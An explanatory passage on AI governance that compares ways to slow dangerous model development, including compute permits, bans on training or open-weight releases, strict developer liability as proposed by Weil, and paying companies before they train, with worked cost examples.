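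In *AI 2040*, most of the money goes from companies to the government, which charges fees for permits to run computing power and robots and distributes most of the proceeds to citizens. Countries also limit growth through tradable permits for computing power, as 80,000 Hours explains. A fund could also buy permits and leave them unused, and nobody could replace the lost computing power unless the government issued more. Giving existing owners some permits free would compensate them without direct public spending, though the government would lose the fees.

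### Prohibition, liability and paying before training

A ban applies to every company at once, including ones that don't exist yet, and nobody can profit by creating a model to be banned. It also doesn't require finding the right price. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could order its companies to slow down today with little preparation. One of its proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least about nine months earlier. They could still sell newer models to customers.

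The AI Futures Project also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and might steal them. If so, a ban at home would give rivals less of an advantage than critics fear. But a ban has no direct force abroad, and it is no better than a purchase at revealing hidden copies. It can also cover more models than necessary. *AI 2040* would ban new advanced open-weight models, although one of its authors conceded in reply to critics that the plan would still work without that ban. Paying the few developers who are about to publish dangerous models would leave the others free to publish.

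The best argument for liability is that developers know their models better than regulators do. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care, as American law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Under ordinary negligence law, liability depends mainly on whether a developer took standard precautions, which may not be good enough for AI.

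Some disasters would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts, so Weil wants additional damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If such near misses were 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, the damages could account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest amount a company could insure, but only up to ten times that amount if near misses were ten times as common.

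Liability can make a purchase cheaper. Suppose keeping the $3 billion model carries a 1 percent chance of an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. A company that had to pay in full would value the model at $2 billion. If it could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, it would value the model at $2.8 billion. The sale contract shouldn't release the company from liability for harm done by a hidden copy, since that would give it more reason to keep one.

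Weil acknowledges that liability has little effect on governments. It would also be hard to sue a developer whose open model helped rivals catch up and led one of them to release a model carelessly. An advance payment could cover both situations if the buyer could verify that the promise was kept.

Paying before training avoids the problem of hidden copies, because there is no file yet. It may also be cheaper. Suppose training costs $500 million and has a 60 percent chance of producing a model worth $3 billion. The company's expected profit is

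0.6 × $3 billion − $0.5 billion = $1.3 billion

so it should accept slightly more than that not to train. Since only 60 percent of the runs would have succeeded, the buyer pays about $2.2 billion for each dangerous model it prevents, still less than the $3 billion it would have to pay afterwards. Inspectors are also much more likely to notice a large training run than a disk in a drawer.

The buyer would have difficulty deciding whom to pay. Ten companies might claim to be planning the same kind of model when only two are. If the buyer paid each of them $1.3 billion, it would spend $13 billion to stop two training runs. It could limit offers to companies that had already reserved enough chips and hired the necessary engineers before the fund opened. It could also rent those chips for the months that training would have taken, and use them for something else. A company might then rent other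 chips for its model, so the contract would still need to bar the company from training the model anywhere.
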